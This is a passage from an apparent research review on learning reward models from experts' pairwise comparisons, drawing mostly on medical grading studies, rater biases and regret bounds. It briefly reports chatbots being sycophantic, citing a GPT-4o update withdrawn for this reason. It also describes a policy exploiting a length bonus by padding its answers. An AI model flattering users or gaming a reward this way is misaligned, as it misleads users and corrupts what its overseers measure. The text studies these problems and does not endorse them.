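The contrast between 0.27 and 0.84 also exaggerates the benefit of comparing, because a constant difference in strictness between experts lowers kappa but not correlation. *Artificial Intelligence for Retinopathy of Prematurity* (2022) reports both measures for 34 members of the committee that maintains the international classification of the disease. Their mean kappa was 0.67 and their mean correlation 0.88, apparently from the same category labels. That kappa is much higher than 0.27, which also shows how much such figures depend on the experts and photographs in a study.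 When Kalpathy-Cramer and colleagues averaged the experts' categories for each photograph, the resulting ranking correlated at 0.92 with the ranking from comparisons. With several experts per photograph, even inconsistent categories contained most of the information that comparisons did.

Cut-points can also move over time. *Plus Disease in Retinopathy of Prematurity* (Moleta, Campbell and colleagues, 2017) compared how experts classified the same 34 photographs in 2007 and 2016. The average rating was higher in 2016 for 30 of them, so experts were diagnosing the disease at an earlier stage. But the order of the photographs hardly changed, with a rank correlation of 0.94 between the two groups. This order came from averaged categories, not paired comparisons. Still, the results suggest that a severity ranking from 2007 would have remained useful in 2016, while a model trained on the 2007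 categories would have missed cases that experts by then called plus disease.

A doctor still needs a cut-point to decide whether to treat, and comparisons don't supply one. In *Improved Training Efficiency for Retinopathy of Prematurity Deep Learning Models*, Hanif, Yıldız and colleagues (2022) trained neural networks on comparisons with a Bradley–Terry loss. To turn a severity score between 0 and 1 into a diagnosis, they had to choose a cut-point themselves, and set it at 0.5. For the comparisons, experts had to pick the worse eye even when two looked alike. With equal numbers of labels, networks trained on comparisons separated healthy from diseased eyes better than networks trained on categories, though the advantage shrank as the training sets grew. With equal numbers of photographs, comparisons helped clearly in only one of two data sets.

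Al-Roubaie (2026), in *Grading Diabetic Retinopathy Using Comparative Assessment*, tested pairwise comparison on an eye disease caused by diabetes. A junior clinician graded 90 photographs directly and also compared them in 3,000 pairs, and did both tasks twice. Comparison wrongly flagged two of the ten healthy eyes as diseased in the first round and none in the second, while direct grading wrongly flagged all ten in both rounds. Both methods caught every diseased eye. This is weak evidence because it comes from one grader and ten healthy photographs. The study also left out pairs from within the same grade of severity, which are the hardest to judge, and does not explain how it converted rankings into diagnoses of disease or no disease. Al-Roubaie concludes that direct grading varied more between rounds, but the published yes/no results for direct grading are identical in both.

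Differences in cut-points may matter less in practice than in a test. The Ophthalmologist's *ROP Variability Across Norway* (2026) describes a study by Austeng and colleagues of all 15 doctors who make independent treatment decisions for retinopathy of prematurity in Norway. One region had treated unusually many babies, but on 180 photographs its centre tended to diagnose plus disease less often than the reference standard, so a low cut-point may not explain the high treatment rate. The doctors knew about the regional difference before the test, which may have influenced their answers. They disagreed mostly about eyes near the borders between categories, and agreed well on clearly normal and clearly diseased ones.

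### What a comparison cancels

Retinal photographs are unusually well suited to pairwise comparison because the experts look for one visible feature and mostly agree on what more of it looks like. Doctors comparing two courses of sepsis treatment have no comparable visible feature to judge by.

In their 2021 book *Noise*, Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein divide unwanted variation in professional judgement in a way that helps to explain the difference. Level noise is variation in overall strictness, such as the eye doctors' cut-points. Pattern noise is a judge's own reaction to particular cases: one doctor may worry more than colleagues about kidney damage but less about a long time on a ventilator. Occasion noise is the difference between a judge's answers to the same case on different days. If $q_i$ is the quality of option $i$ that judges see on average, judge $j$'s impression of it on one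 occasion is

$$x_{ij} = q_i + b_j + c_{ij} + e_{ij}$$

where $b_j$ is level noise, $c_{ij}$ pattern noise and $e_{ij}$ occasion noise. When the same judge compares A with B, the difference between the two impressions is

$$x_{Aj} - x_{Bj} = (q_A - q_B) + (c_{Aj} - c_{Bj}) + (e_{Aj} - e_{Bj})$$

The judge's strictness $b_j$ cancels because it applies equally to both options. Pattern noise and occasion noise remain, so comparisons help most where experts differ mainly in strictness, as the eye doctors do.

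*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) measured how much strictness matters in a different kind of medical judgement. HealthBench is a set of health conversations that OpenAI created to test chatbots. A physician reads a conversation, a chatbot's response and one criterion, and marks the criterion as met or not met. The data contain 60,896 judgements by 186 physicians on 29,511 cases, each pairing one response with one criterion. Nearly all cases had exactly two physicians, and physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases. They marked criteria as met 77% of the time, so two physicians who answered at random at that rate would disagree on 35% of cases. That puts kappa a little under 0.4.

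The physician's identity explained only 2.4% of the variance in the labels. The criterion explained 15.8%, because some criteria are easier to meet. Borgohain and Mariathas attribute the remaining 81.8% to pattern and occasion noise. This overstates the noise, because their model has no term for the case itself, so the remainder also includes real differences between cases, such as when one response plainly meets a criterion and another plainly doesn't. For yes/no labels, the variance within a case is half the rate at which two physicians disagree, so it is about 0.11 here, out of a total variance of 0.18. By this rough estimate, noise of all kinds makes up about 60% of the variance, and real differences between cases account for over 20%.

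Even so, removing differences in strictness would reduce the noise by only about 4%. These were yes/no judgements of single responses, so they aren't direct evidence of what would happen with pairs. Comparing two responses to the same question might cancel some pattern noise as well, if a physician's view of the patient affects how they judge both responses equally. But a gain as large as the eye doctors got from comparing is unlikely here.

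### Missing information and real uncertainty

A panel of physicians had separately labelled some of the HealthBench conversations by the kind of uncertainty they contained. In some, the user had left out something important or asked an ambiguous question. In others, the information was complete but medicine has no settled answer. Borgohain and Mariathas matched these labels to 8,526 cases:

| Conversation | Cases | Share disputed | Odds ratio |
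|---|---|---|---|
| No uncertainty | 2,730 | 13.2% | (baseline) |
| Medical uncertainty only | 2,376 | 13.4% | 1.01 |
| Missing or ambiguous information | 3,420 | 28.0% | 2.55 |

An odds ratio of 2.55 means the odds of a dispute were about two and a half times as high as in conversations with no uncertainty.

A likely reason is that physicians fill in missing details differently. If a user asks about a painkiller without mentioning age or kidney disease, one physician may picture a healthy 30-year-old and another a frail 80-year-old, and a response that suits one patient could harm the other. When medicine has no settled answer, physicians usually know it, so they can agree that a good response admits the uncertainty even if they would choose different treatments. The result is about judging responses, so it doesn't show that physicians would agree on which of two uncertain treatments is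 better.

The finding suggests that designers should give experts fuller records before collecting more judgements. This would not remove most disagreement, because the type of uncertainty explained only about 3% of the variation in whether physicians disagreed. Borgohain and Mariathas found little else that predicted disagreement. None of the 300 comparisons between medical specialties showed a clear difference, and a program that used the full text of each case predicted disagreement no better than chance. Physicians mostly agreed on clearly good responses and split on borderline ones, although part of this pattern is built in because the measure of quality came from the same labels. If the same holds for pairs, experts will be least consistent on the closest pairs, which a hospital might choose in order to learn the most from each question.

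### Criteria that experts can't state

In *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, a study outside medicine, Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026) tested whether asking experts to explain their standards and giving the explanations to the model reduces disagreement. Nine experts, three language-technology researchers and six people from the IT industry, scored patent-based business proposals on qualities such as technical validity, market size and innovativeness. They also filled in a questionnaire about their background, criteria and reasons for scoring particular examples as they did.

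Lin and colleagues then adapted a small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, to predict each expert's scores. One method they used was model editing, which changes a limited part of what a model has learned. Editing with the expert's background and a few scored examples raised the share of exact matches from about 18% to 28%. Adding the expert's stated criteria lowered accuracy for seven of the nine experts, by as much as 13 percentage points, and raised it for only one. With their reasoning added too, accuracy was still lower for seven experts than with background alone.

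Lin and colleagues suggest that the experts rely partly on tacit judgement, which they can't put into words. They also note that the experts wrote down their criteria after scoring, so some explanations may be rationalisations. A small model may also make poor use of long instructions. Exact matching is a harsh test, since a model that put every proposal in the right order but scored each one a point too high would get no credit. The results support learning from experts' choices instead of their stated rules, but they don't prove that the rules are wrong.

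About three months later, the experts scored some of the proposals again. Only 37.5% of the scores stayed the same, while 37.5% rose by one point and 25% fell by one. Lin and colleagues don't say how many scores they collected, but all three percentages are multiples of one eighth, so there may have been as few as eight. The exact figures therefore deserve little weight.

Still, they show how an expert's scores can change often while the order stays fairly stable. Suppose an expert first scores two proposals one point apart, and each score later shifts independently at those rates. The order reverses only if the higher score falls and the lower one rises, which happens 9% of the time. The two scores tie 23% of the time. Proposals three or more points apart always keep their order. Most comparisons derived from these scores would therefore stay the same, even though more than half of the scores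 had changed.

### Asking the same expert twice

Borgohain and Mariathas could not separate pattern noise from occasion noise because no physician judged the same case twice. They cite a study by Jackson and colleagues in which pathologists who diagnosed the same breast biopsies twice repeated their own diagnosis of atypia (abnormal cells that are not cancer) only 53% of the time. They also cite a study by Elmore and colleagues that found 48% agreement between pathologists on atypia. The two studies may not have measured agreement in the same way, but the figures suggest that much of the apparent disagreement between experts comes from each expert's own inconsistency.

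Those were diagnoses, and cut-points may explain some of the changes. For a reward model, the more useful figure is how often an expert repeats the same choice between two options. Suppose experts prefer A to B in 73% of judgements. If every expert wavers at that rate, each will give the same answer twice in only

$$0.73^2 + 0.27^2 \approx 61\%$$

of repeats. If 73% of the experts firmly prefer A and the rest firmly prefer B, every repeat will match. The two groups give the same percentages the first time, so only repeated questions can tell them apart.

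Li, Chang and colleagues (2020) repeated some comparisons in their study of knee X-rays, *Siamese neural networks for continuous disease severity evaluation and change detection*. Two specialist radiologists and a trainee made 5,446 comparisons among 100 images, enough to cover all 4,950 possible pairs and repeat about a tenth of them. Li and colleagues used the answers to rank the images by severity. Al-Roubaie's clinician judged all 3,000 pairs twice, but the published comparison between rounds is the number of photographs whose diagnosis changed, which was two out of 90. Many answers could have changed without changing whether a photograph was classed as healthy or diseased.

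### Counting cycles

An expert can also be inconsistent within a single set of answers. In *On the Method of Paired Comparisons* (1940), Maurice Kendall and Bernard Babington Smith measured this by counting circular triads, which are sets of three options that an expert ranks in a cycle. If the expert judges every pair of $n$ options once, without ties, and option $i$ wins $a_i$ of its comparisons, the number of circular triads is

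$$d = \binom{n}{3} - \sum_i \binom{a_i}{2}$$

The first term counts all sets of three options. In every set without a cycle, exactly one option beats the other two, and an option with $a_i$ wins does so in $\binom{a_i}{2}$ sets. Subtracting the sets without a cycle leaves the number of cycles.

Suppose an expert compares every pair of five treatments, and the treatments win 4, 3, 1, 1 and 1 comparisons. Of the ten possible sets of three, the first treatment beats both others in six and the second does so in three. The remaining set, made up of the three treatments with one win each, is circular. Kendall and Babington Smith divided the number of circular sets by the largest possible number, which is 5 for five options, and subtracted the result from 1 to get a coefficient of consistence, here 0.8. An expert who flipped a coin for every pair would produce 2.5 circular sets on average and score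 about 0.5, so a middling coefficient can result from guessing.

A few cycles also don't prove that the Bradley–Terry model is wrong. If an expert follows the model exactly and chooses A over B 73% of the time, B over C 62% and A over C 82%, then judging each pair once and independently will produce a cycle 17% of the time. Accidental cycles are more common when the options are close in value. To show that an expert's preferences really are cyclic, researchers have to ask about the same pairs many times.

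### Do people really prefer in circles?

In *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969), Amos Tversky tested whether people's choices between gambles could form a cycle. Across five gambles, the chance of winning rose from 7/24 to 11/24 while the prize fell from $5.00 to $4.00 in steps of 25 cents. He expected people to overlook the small difference in chances between neighbouring gambles and choose the larger prize, but to notice the large difference between the first and last gambles and choose the better chance. They would then prefer each gamble to the next, but the last to the first. He picked eight students whose early choices had hinted at this pattern and gave each of them every pair 20 times. Most of the eight showed the predicted cycle.

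A doctor could fall into the same pattern. Suppose three drugs give survival rates of 84%, 82% and 80%, and the drugs with lower survival get patients off the ventilator sooner. If the doctor ignores a two-point difference in survival, they will prefer the second drug to the first and the third to the second. But if they think four points are too many to ignore, they will prefer the first drug to the third.

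Tversky's test relied on weak stochastic transitivity, the rule that someone who chooses A over B at least half the time, and B over C at least half the time, should also choose A over C at least half the time. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, reply that people can break this rule without ever holding a circular preference. Someone who switches from day to day between the three clinicians' rotated rankings, using each equally often, would produce the same 2:1 cycle as the group, even though their ranking on any given day would be consistent.

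They use a different test. Any single ranking can satisfy at most two of the preferences A over B, B over C and C over A, so if every choice comes from some ranking, then

$$P(A \succ B) + P(B \succ C) + P(C \succ A) \le 2$$

For the rotating expert, the sum is exactly 2. If someone made each of the three choices 75% of the time, the sum would be 2.25, and no mixture of rankings could explain it. The earlier example of 73%, 62% and 55% gives 0.73 + 0.62 + 0.45 = 1.80, which is within the limit of 2. Regenwetter and colleagues reexamined Tversky's data and more than 20 other studies, and found many of the results consistent with transitive preferences.

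This argument weakens the case for real cycles without ruling them out. An expert who preferred A to B, B to C and C to A on half the days, and the reverse on the rest, would choose each option in a pair 50% of the time and pass the test. Overall percentages can't reveal these cycles, but the order of an expert's answers within one sitting would.

The dispute may not affect a reward model's scores. If nobody records which answers came from the same sitting, the rotating expert and one who truly prefers in a circle can leave identical percentages, and the Bradley–Terry fit gives three equal scores in both cases. The dispute does affect the remedy, because an expert whose ranking changes from day to day can give a usable ranking in one sitting, and designers can then ask why it changed, whereas an expert who prefers in a circle has no ranking to give. Tversky selected students for their inconsistency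 and had them choose between small gambles, so his results don't show how often doctors would produce cycles.

### Agreement without accuracy

Experts can be perfectly consistent and still wrong. In Al-Roubaie's pilot, all ten healthy eyes were labelled as diseased in both rounds of direct grading.

Agreement between experts limits how accurate they can be but doesn't guarantee that they are accurate. Suppose two equally good experts give severity scores that correlate at 0.84, and their mistakes don't tend to cancel out. Each expert's scores can then correlate with the true severity at no more than $\sqrt{0.84}$, or about 0.92. They reach that maximum only if their mistakes are unrelated. If both rely on the same misleading feature, their scores could still correlate at 0.84 with each other but much less, or not at all, with the true severity.

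Studies of retinopathy of prematurity can't fully avoid this problem, because the reference diagnosis comes from expert judgement. Campbell and colleagues based it on three graders' readings of the photographs and on the clinical examination. The experts of 2007 and 2016 agreed almost perfectly on which eyes looked worse but disagreed about which babies had plus disease. Only the babies' later eyesight could show which cut-point for plus disease was better. In sepsis, doctors may likewise agree about two hospital stays only because they all know which patient survived.

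## Systematic bias in expert judgement

Researchers can measure how much knowing a patient's outcome sways doctors' judgement of the care by changing the outcome and leaving the care the same. *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care* (Caplan, Posner and Cheney, 1991) did this with 21 cases in which an anaesthetic had injured a patient. Each case had a second version, identical except that a temporary injury became permanent or a permanent one became temporary. The 112 practising anaesthetists in the study, who didn't know its purpose, read one version of each case and rated the care as appropriate, less than appropriate or impossible to judge.

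Making the injury permanent lowered the share of "appropriate" ratings by 31 percentage points, and making it temporary raised the share by 28 points. The anaesthetists rated care significantly more harshly in the permanent version in 15 of the 21 pairs. On the logistic scale that reward models use, a 31-point fall equals a shift of at least 1.28, whatever the starting share. If comparisons shifted by the same amount, experts would prefer the stay with the milder injury in about 78% of judgements even when the care was equally good.

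Judging a decision by its outcome breaks the assumption that its score depends only on the patient's state and the doctor's action at that moment. This does no harm if designers ask which patient did better, because the outcome is then part of the question. If they ask which patient received better care, as the regret model requires, the answers will mix the quality of care with luck. Comparing two hospital stays cancels the effect only when both patients had similar outcomes.

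The same bias can make experts look more reliable than they are. *Mortality/Morbidity Committee Reviews International Safety Studies* (Cooper, 1992) summarises a talk by Cheney about pairs of reviewers who independently read the same malpractice claims. The reviewers agreed only slightly in their judgements of the care when the injury was temporary. Agreement was fair to good when the injury was permanent, but possibly only because reviewers tend to condemn care that led to permanent injury.

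The size of the effect may depend on the question. In a survey based on malpractice cases, changing the patient's outcome hardly affected how many physicians thought the patient should have seen a specialist. That question is about a specific action, whereas a question about "appropriate care" leaves more room for the outcome to influence the answer.

### The same figures in different words

McNeil, Pauker, Sox and colleagues (1982), in *On the elicitation of preferences for alternative therapies*, asked 424 physicians, 491 graduate students and 238 patients to imagine they had lung cancer and choose between surgery and radiation. Some read that of 100 people who have surgery, 90 survive the treatment, 68 are alive after one year and 34 are alive after five years, while the figures for radiation are 100, 77 and 22. Others read the same outcomes as the number who had died by the same three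 points, which was 10, 32 and 66 with surgery and 0, 23 and 78 with radiation.

All three groups chose surgery more often in the survival version. *Numbers do not add up!* (Macchi and Zulato, 2021) reports that overall 75% chose surgery in the survival version and 58% in the mortality version. For the doctors alone, Statistics.com's *Puzzle* gives 84% and 50%, but it is a second-hand account and calls them surgeons. McNeil and colleagues also found that people chose surgery more often when the treatments were named than when they were not.

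A reward model gives each option one score, but here the score depends on the wording. Overall, surgery scores 1.10 above radiation in the survival version and only 0.32 above it in the mortality version. The wording applies to both treatments, but its effect doesn't cancel out as a judge's strictness does. This is probably because talk of death draws attention to the ten patients who die during treatment, and only surgery has such deaths.

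Macchi and Zulato repeated the experiment with 150 Italian students, 50 of them in medicine, and found an even larger effect, with 81% choosing surgery in the survival version and 20% in the mortality version. But several students complained that the numbers were wrong. They had added 10, 32 and 66 deaths to get 108 out of 100, although the 66 already includes the 10 and the 32.

In a second experiment, with 180 students, Macchi and Zulato told some participants that 10 people die during surgery, "22 more" within a year and "34 more" within five years. Of these participants, 71% chose surgery, compared with 73% of those who read a similarly clarified survival version. With the original wording, 22% chose surgery after reading the mortality version and 64% after reading the survival version. In a third experiment, which tested only the mortality version on 430 people online, 17% chose surgery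 with the original wording and 69% with the clearer one.

In these groups, most of the framing effect came from misreading a table of deaths. Participants in the second and third experiments did not have to be doctors, so doctors may still respond to the wording when they understand the numbers. This result is mostly encouraging for a hospital collecting comparisons, since rewriting a form is easier than retraining experts. The hospital would need to test the form first, because a reward model fitted to comparisons from a misread form would show no sign of a problem.

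### Adding a second drug

Redelmeier and Shafir (1995), in *Medical decision making in situations that offer multiple alternatives*, analysed replies from 287 family physicians in Ontario about a patient with osteoarthritis. When one new drug was available, 72% prescribed it, but when two were available, only 53% prescribed either. Redelmeier and Shafir suggest that some physicians found the choice so difficult that they started neither drug. They saw similar effects among 352 neurologists and neurosurgeons deciding about carotid artery surgery.

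This conflicts with Plackett–Luce, which extends Bradley–Terry to more than two options. If 72% prescribe the drug when it is the only one available, its score is 0.94 higher than the score for no drug. Adding a second drug with the same score should raise the share who prescribe something to 84%, and even a useless second drug could not lower the share below 72%.

Two later studies did not replicate this finding. In *Human decision-making in medicine*, Roswarski gave the osteoarthritis scenario to physicians in a study of 190 participants and found no difference between offering one drug and offering two. In *Multiple Suggested Care Alternatives and Decision-Making of Primary Care Physicians*, Altinger, Maher and colleagues (2025) ran a randomised trial with 402 US physicians and found the opposite effect. Across two scenarios, physicians chose an alternative to the current plan in 44% of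 decisions when they saw one alternative and in 62% when they saw two or more.

One of the scenarios involved a patient with back pain who wants more of an opioid. An alert suggests one or more NSAIDs, a family of anti-inflammatory painkillers, instead. The last column of the table shows what Plackett–Luce predicts if every NSAID has the same score:

| NSAIDs offered | Physicians | Chose an NSAID | Predicted |
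|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 30.5% | (baseline) |
| 2 | 67 | 55.2% | 46.7% |
| 3 | 68 | 58.8% | 56.8% |
| 4 | 67 | 55.2% | 63.7% |

Chance could easily move each of the last three observed figures by six points, so they don't clearly contradict the model. But the increase is hard to justify on medical grounds. Altinger and colleagues chose drugs with similar benefits and risks, so a physician who rejects one has little reason to accept another. Altinger and colleagues suggest that physicians may take a longer list as a hint about which kind of treatment is recommended. If so, the number of options still biases physicians, but in the opposite direction from the one Redelmeier and Shafir reported.

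Pairwise comparison mostly avoids this problem because the expert always sees two options. In an interview for Stanford University News Service's *Common psychological pitfall can skew complex medical decisions*, Redelmeier recommends a pairwise comparison as a remedy, in which a doctor who has chosen an option identifies the second-best one and checks that the first is better. The problem returns if designers ask for rankings of three or more options, which they might do to separate hidden groups of experts, or if they add "neither" as an answer.

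### How a bias becomes a reward

Let $q$ be the quality of an option, and let $f$ be 1 if the option has some irrelevant feature, such as unusually thorough notes, and 0 if it doesn't. If experts otherwise follow the Bradley–Terry model but give the feature a constant bonus $b$, then

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\big((q_A + b f_A) - (q_B + b f_B)\big)$$

$$\Rightarrow \quad r(x) = q(x) + b f(x) + \text{constant}$$

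The second line follows because the loss is lowest when the model predicts the experts' true percentages, and these percentages determine every score gap if the comparisons link all the options. Neither line contains the number of judgements. In the earlier example, experts give thorough notes a bonus of 0.5, although the correct bonus is zero. If they compare equally good stays, one with thorough notes and one without, the estimated bonus will typically be within about 0.2 of 0.5 after 100 comparisons and within about 0.02 after 10,000.

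The effect of a bias depends on whether the policy controls the feature that raters favour. A chatbot, for example, can make its answers longer. If raters give a bonus of 0.1 for every hundred words, 500 words of padding earn as much reward as a real improvement of 0.5. Simulations can estimate how much performance suffers when a policy pursues such a bonus.

The bonus for thorough notes can affect which treatments a policy recommends, even though the policy can't write notes. Suppose the reward model's only inputs are measurements and doses, and thorough notes accompany 80% of stays with early vasopressors but 40% of other stays. Because the model can't reward the notes directly, it gives early vasopressors part of the bonus, roughly 0.5 × (0.8 − 0.4) = 0.2. The policy will then slightly favour early vasopressors because the doctors who used them wrote thorough notes more often.

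### Length, tone and agreement

Most evidence on bias in judgements of text comes from people rating chatbots. Three studies from 2023 identified the main suspected biases. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal et al.) found that training a chatbot with a reward for length alone produced most of the improvement gained from a learned reward model. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking et al.) compared answers that language models had written in more and less assertive styles, and found that raters noticed fewer factual errors in the more assertive ones. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma et al.) found that raters were more likely to prefer an answer that matched the user's views. In 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model because it was sycophantic, meaning that it tended to tell users what they wanted to hear.

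These studies didn't test doctors judging medical answers. Physicians should be better at spotting confident mistakes in their own field, but the outcome swayed the anaesthetists even though they too were judging their own field.

These problems remained three years later. In *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026) list recent reports of chatbots that are too wordy, agreeable, vague or heavily formatted, and try to find which features of the training data lead reward models to encourage such answers.

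They used two public collections of conversations in which users had picked the response they preferred. PRISM has about 58,000 pairs, with responses from 21 different chatbots. Community has about 137,000 pairs, and all the responses to a given message come from the same chatbot. For each collection, Verhoeven and colleagues trained the same small reward model 25 times on different subsets of users, so that each pair was in the training data 20 times and absent 5 times. They measured memorisation as

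$$\text{memorisation} = \mathbb{E}\big[P(\text{user's choice}) \mid \text{pair in training}\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[P(\text{user's choice}) \mid \text{pair left out}\big]$$

If the models give a user's choice a probability of 90% after training on it and 40% otherwise, the memorisation score is 0.5. A high score means the general rules a model learned from other users did not predict this choice. Verhoeven and colleagues then predicted the scores from 84 features of each response, such as length, politeness and agreement with the user, and from information about the users and chatbots. These features explained 39% of the variation in memorisation in PRISM and 33% in Community.

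In PRISM, the strongest predictor of which response people preferred was the chatbot that wrote it. The reward models were not given the chatbot's name, but each chatbot has a recognisable style. On new pairs, the models did well when a generally popular chatbot won and badly when it lost, and they had to memorise the exceptions during training. Style is partly a fair guide to quality, because the popular chatbots tended to write the answers that people preferred, but a good answer from an unpopular chatbot will score too low. A reward model trained on hospital records could have the same problem if it recognises a hospital by its measurement habits and gives all of that hospital's patients higher scores.

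The reward models learned a general rule that longer and more complex responses are better, but had to memorise the pairs that broke it. They relied on the rule more for new pairs than for pairs they had trained on. In PRISM, the pairs with the highest memorisation scores often had a very short preferred response, sometimes a single word. Similarly, the models easily predicted that users would prefer a response that complied with their request, but had to memorise cases where users preferred a refusal.

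Contrary to the usual account, Verhoeven and colleagues' three measures of sycophancy together explained little. The models predicted new choices less accurately when only the winning response accepted the user's framing without question, so they had not learned to expect users to prefer such responses. This doesn't refute Sharma and colleagues, because accepting someone's framing is not the same as endorsing a false belief, but it does suggest that sycophancy is harder to detect in preference data than length is.

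In Community, the way the researchers recruited users also affected the results. The reward models did badly on new pairs from less educated users, almost all of whom had joined in a second round of recruitment. Verhoeven and colleagues found no difference in these users' English or choice of topics, and concluded that the models were memorising a quirk of the data set. But these users may want different answers, in which case it would be a mistake to call their preferences a quirk.

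The models mostly memorised pairs in which the user strongly preferred one response, whereas Verhoeven and colleagues had expected a good reward model to learn obvious cases from general rules and memorise the difficult ones. The training method partly explains this in PRISM, because it took the strength of the preference into account, but the same pattern appeared in Community, where the training did not.

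The study used only five models trained without each pair, so the pairs' scores are rough estimates. The features are associated with memorisation but may not cause it. A smaller version of the experiment with a larger model led to the same conclusions. The users were members of the public, so the study shows how reward models pick up shortcuts but not which ones they would pick up from doctors' judgements.

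### Countermeasures and what they miss

The direct way to avoid outcome bias is to hide the outcome from experts, since telling them to ignore it may not work. In psychological experiments, people rated the same decision more highly when it turned out well, even though those who were asked said that the outcome should not count. Hiding the outcome is difficult in sepsis, because each new set of measurements shows how the patient responded to the last dose. Designers could show experts the record up to a single decision and ask only about that decision, but they would then need many more judgements to cover a three-day stay.

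Experts who can't see the outcome also have to rely on what they already believe about the treatments. If most doctors overrate a drug, hiding the deaths of patients who received it keeps them from correcting the mistake. Hiding outcomes therefore makes most sense when experts know which treatments work and the main risk is that they would judge a decision by its lucky or unlucky result. It doesn't reduce bias caused by wording or by the quality of the notes.

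Swapping the order of the options largely corrects a bias toward whichever comes first. Suppose A is 1.0 better than B and appearing first adds 0.5 to an option's apparent value. If A always comes first, the fitted gap is 1.5. If each comes first half the time, experts prefer A in 72% of judgements and the fitted gap is 0.94, close to the true value. Swapping doesn't correct biases toward length or tone, because an answer keeps the same length and tone in either position.

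*Clinicians' preferences for managing aneurysmal subarachnoid hemorrhage using endothelin receptor antagonists* (Heidenreich, Trapali and colleagues, 2023) randomised the order of questions, options and features for 350 clinicians. It had no fixed-order comparison, so it can't show how much randomising changed their answers. The questions are more interesting as a way to strip out irrelevant information. Clinicians chose the best and worst of three imaginary drugs for patients with bleeding around the brain. Each drug was described only by the chance of a later loss of blood supply to the brain and the risks of lung complications, low blood pressure and anaemia, all given as numbers.

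Clinicians had no notes or patient outcomes to read, so they could weigh only the four numbers. They would accept a rise of 20 percentage points in lung complications if the chance of losing blood supply fell by at least 8.1 points. The wording could still influence them, however. They read that doctors can correct the low blood pressure and that the anaemia is usually reversible, which may be one reason they gave these risks little weight. This method also works only when designers know in advance which features matter, and if they knew that for sepsis, they would have less need to learn a reward from comparisons.

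A milder version of the same idea is to ask experts about one quality at a time, such as accuracy and then clarity. This helps when experts mix up two criteria, but not when one quality distorts how they see another. In Hosking and colleagues' study, an assertive tone misled raters even though they were looking specifically for errors.

Designers can control for length bias by having experts compare only answers of similar length. Any bonus for length then cancels within each pair, but the comparisons also contain no information about how to score length. The reward model may still favour long answers because of its earlier training, and the new data would not correct this. Alternatively, designers can mix lengths and discard pairs until the longer answer wins half the time. This removes the bonus, but it would also remove a justified preference for longer answers.

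Modelling the bias runs into the same difficulty. Designers can add a length term to the reward model, fit it with the rest of the model and drop it when they train the policy. But if length has a real value $a$ and a bias $b$, comparisons reveal only $a + b$. A total of 0.5 could be all real value or all bias, and dropping the term is right only if it is all bias.

An experiment like Caplan and colleagues' can separate the two, and it is the only countermeasure discussed here that measures the bias before removing it. The designers take one hospital stay, write a short and a thorough set of notes with the same medical content, and randomly choose which version to pair with another stay. The difference in the stay's log odds of winning between the two versions estimates $b$, which the designers can then subtract. Each suspected feature needs its own experiment, and one estimate may not fit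 every case. In Caplan and colleagues' experiment, the outcome had a clear effect in only 15 of the 21 anaesthetic cases.

*DynaCF* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) automates part of this idea during training. It rewrites responses without changing their meaning and checks how far the reward model's score gap moves, or whether its preference reverses. It then gives pairs that are sensitive to these rewrites less weight in the loss. Liu and colleagues report that this consistently made reward models more robust. The method can catch only the shortcuts that the rewrites change, and it tests the model's reaction instead of the expert's. It couldn't remove outcome bias, because changing a death to a recovery changes the meaning of the record.

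Testing on new comparisons from the same source won't reveal these problems, because the same shortcuts will work there. Verhoeven and colleagues recommend leaving whole groups of users or whole chatbots out of the training data and testing on those. A hospital could similarly test its reward model on another hospital's patients and doctors. This would show whether the model rewards local habits, but not whether it has learned a bias that doctors everywhere share.

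Replacing the experts with language models introduces another bias. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions*, Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues (2026) had ten physicians and nine language models mark answers to 3,800 medical questions. The best model agreed with the physicians' consensus almost as well as individual physicians did (kappa 0.69 versus 0.71). But four of the five models that also wrote answers marked their own more generously than models from other families did. Physicians declined to judge more often as the questions got harder, while seven of the nine models gave a verdict on at least 99% of the answers.

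## Mathematical results on optimising a learned reward

A reward model can predict new comparisons well and still produce a bad policy. Suppose doctors gave a very large first dose of a vasopressor in one stay out of a thousand, and the reward model scores that dose far too highly but scores everything else correctly. About 0.2% of random pairs include such a stay, so the mistake lowers the model's accuracy by at most 0.2 percentage points. But a policy trained on the scores could give the dose to every patient.

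*The Alignment Ceiling* calls this problem objective mismatch, a term from research on programs that learn to predict how their surroundings will respond and plan with those predictions. It reports that reward models for chatbots often predicted at most 60–75% of new choices in studies from 2022. This isn't necessarily a bad sign, because if experts prefer A to B in 73% of judgements, even a perfect model guesses right only 73% of the time.

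Even with unlimited comparisons of the same kind and experts who follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly, Pukdee and colleagues can guarantee correct predictions only for the pairs in the data.

### From average error to regret

A policy's regret is the difference between the average true reward of the best policy and its own. Bounding it requires a measure of how far the new policy departs from recorded practice. Let $d^{\mu}_t(s,a)$ be the share of recorded stays with state $s$ and action $a$ at step $t$, and $d^{\pi}_t(s,a)$ the share that policy $\pi$ would produce. Then

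$$C(\pi) = \max_{t,s,a} \frac{d^{\pi}_t(s,a)}{d^{\mu}_t(s,a)}$$

A low $C(\pi)$ means that the data have good coverage of the policy, because clinicians often did what it would do. Let $\varepsilon$ be the reward model's average error per recorded stay, adding up the size of the error at every step. On the new policy's stays, the average error can be at most $C(\pi)$ times as large. If $\hat\pi$ maximises the learned score and $\pi^*$ is the best policy, the score undervalues $\pi^*$ by at most $C(\pi^*)\varepsilon$ and overvalues $\hat\pi$ by at most $C(\hat\pi)\varepsilon$, so

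$$\text{regret}(\hat\pi) \le \big(C(\pi^*) + C(\hat\pi)\big)\,\varepsilon$$

In the vasopressor example, suppose the model scores the large dose 5 points too high. The average error in the records is only 0.005, but $C$ is 1,000 for a policy that always gives the dose, so the error on stays under that policy can reach 5. If no patient had received the dose, the recorded error would be zero, $C$ would be infinite and the bound would be uninformative. A low average error therefore can't guarantee low regret without a condition on coverage.

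### Picking the highest score

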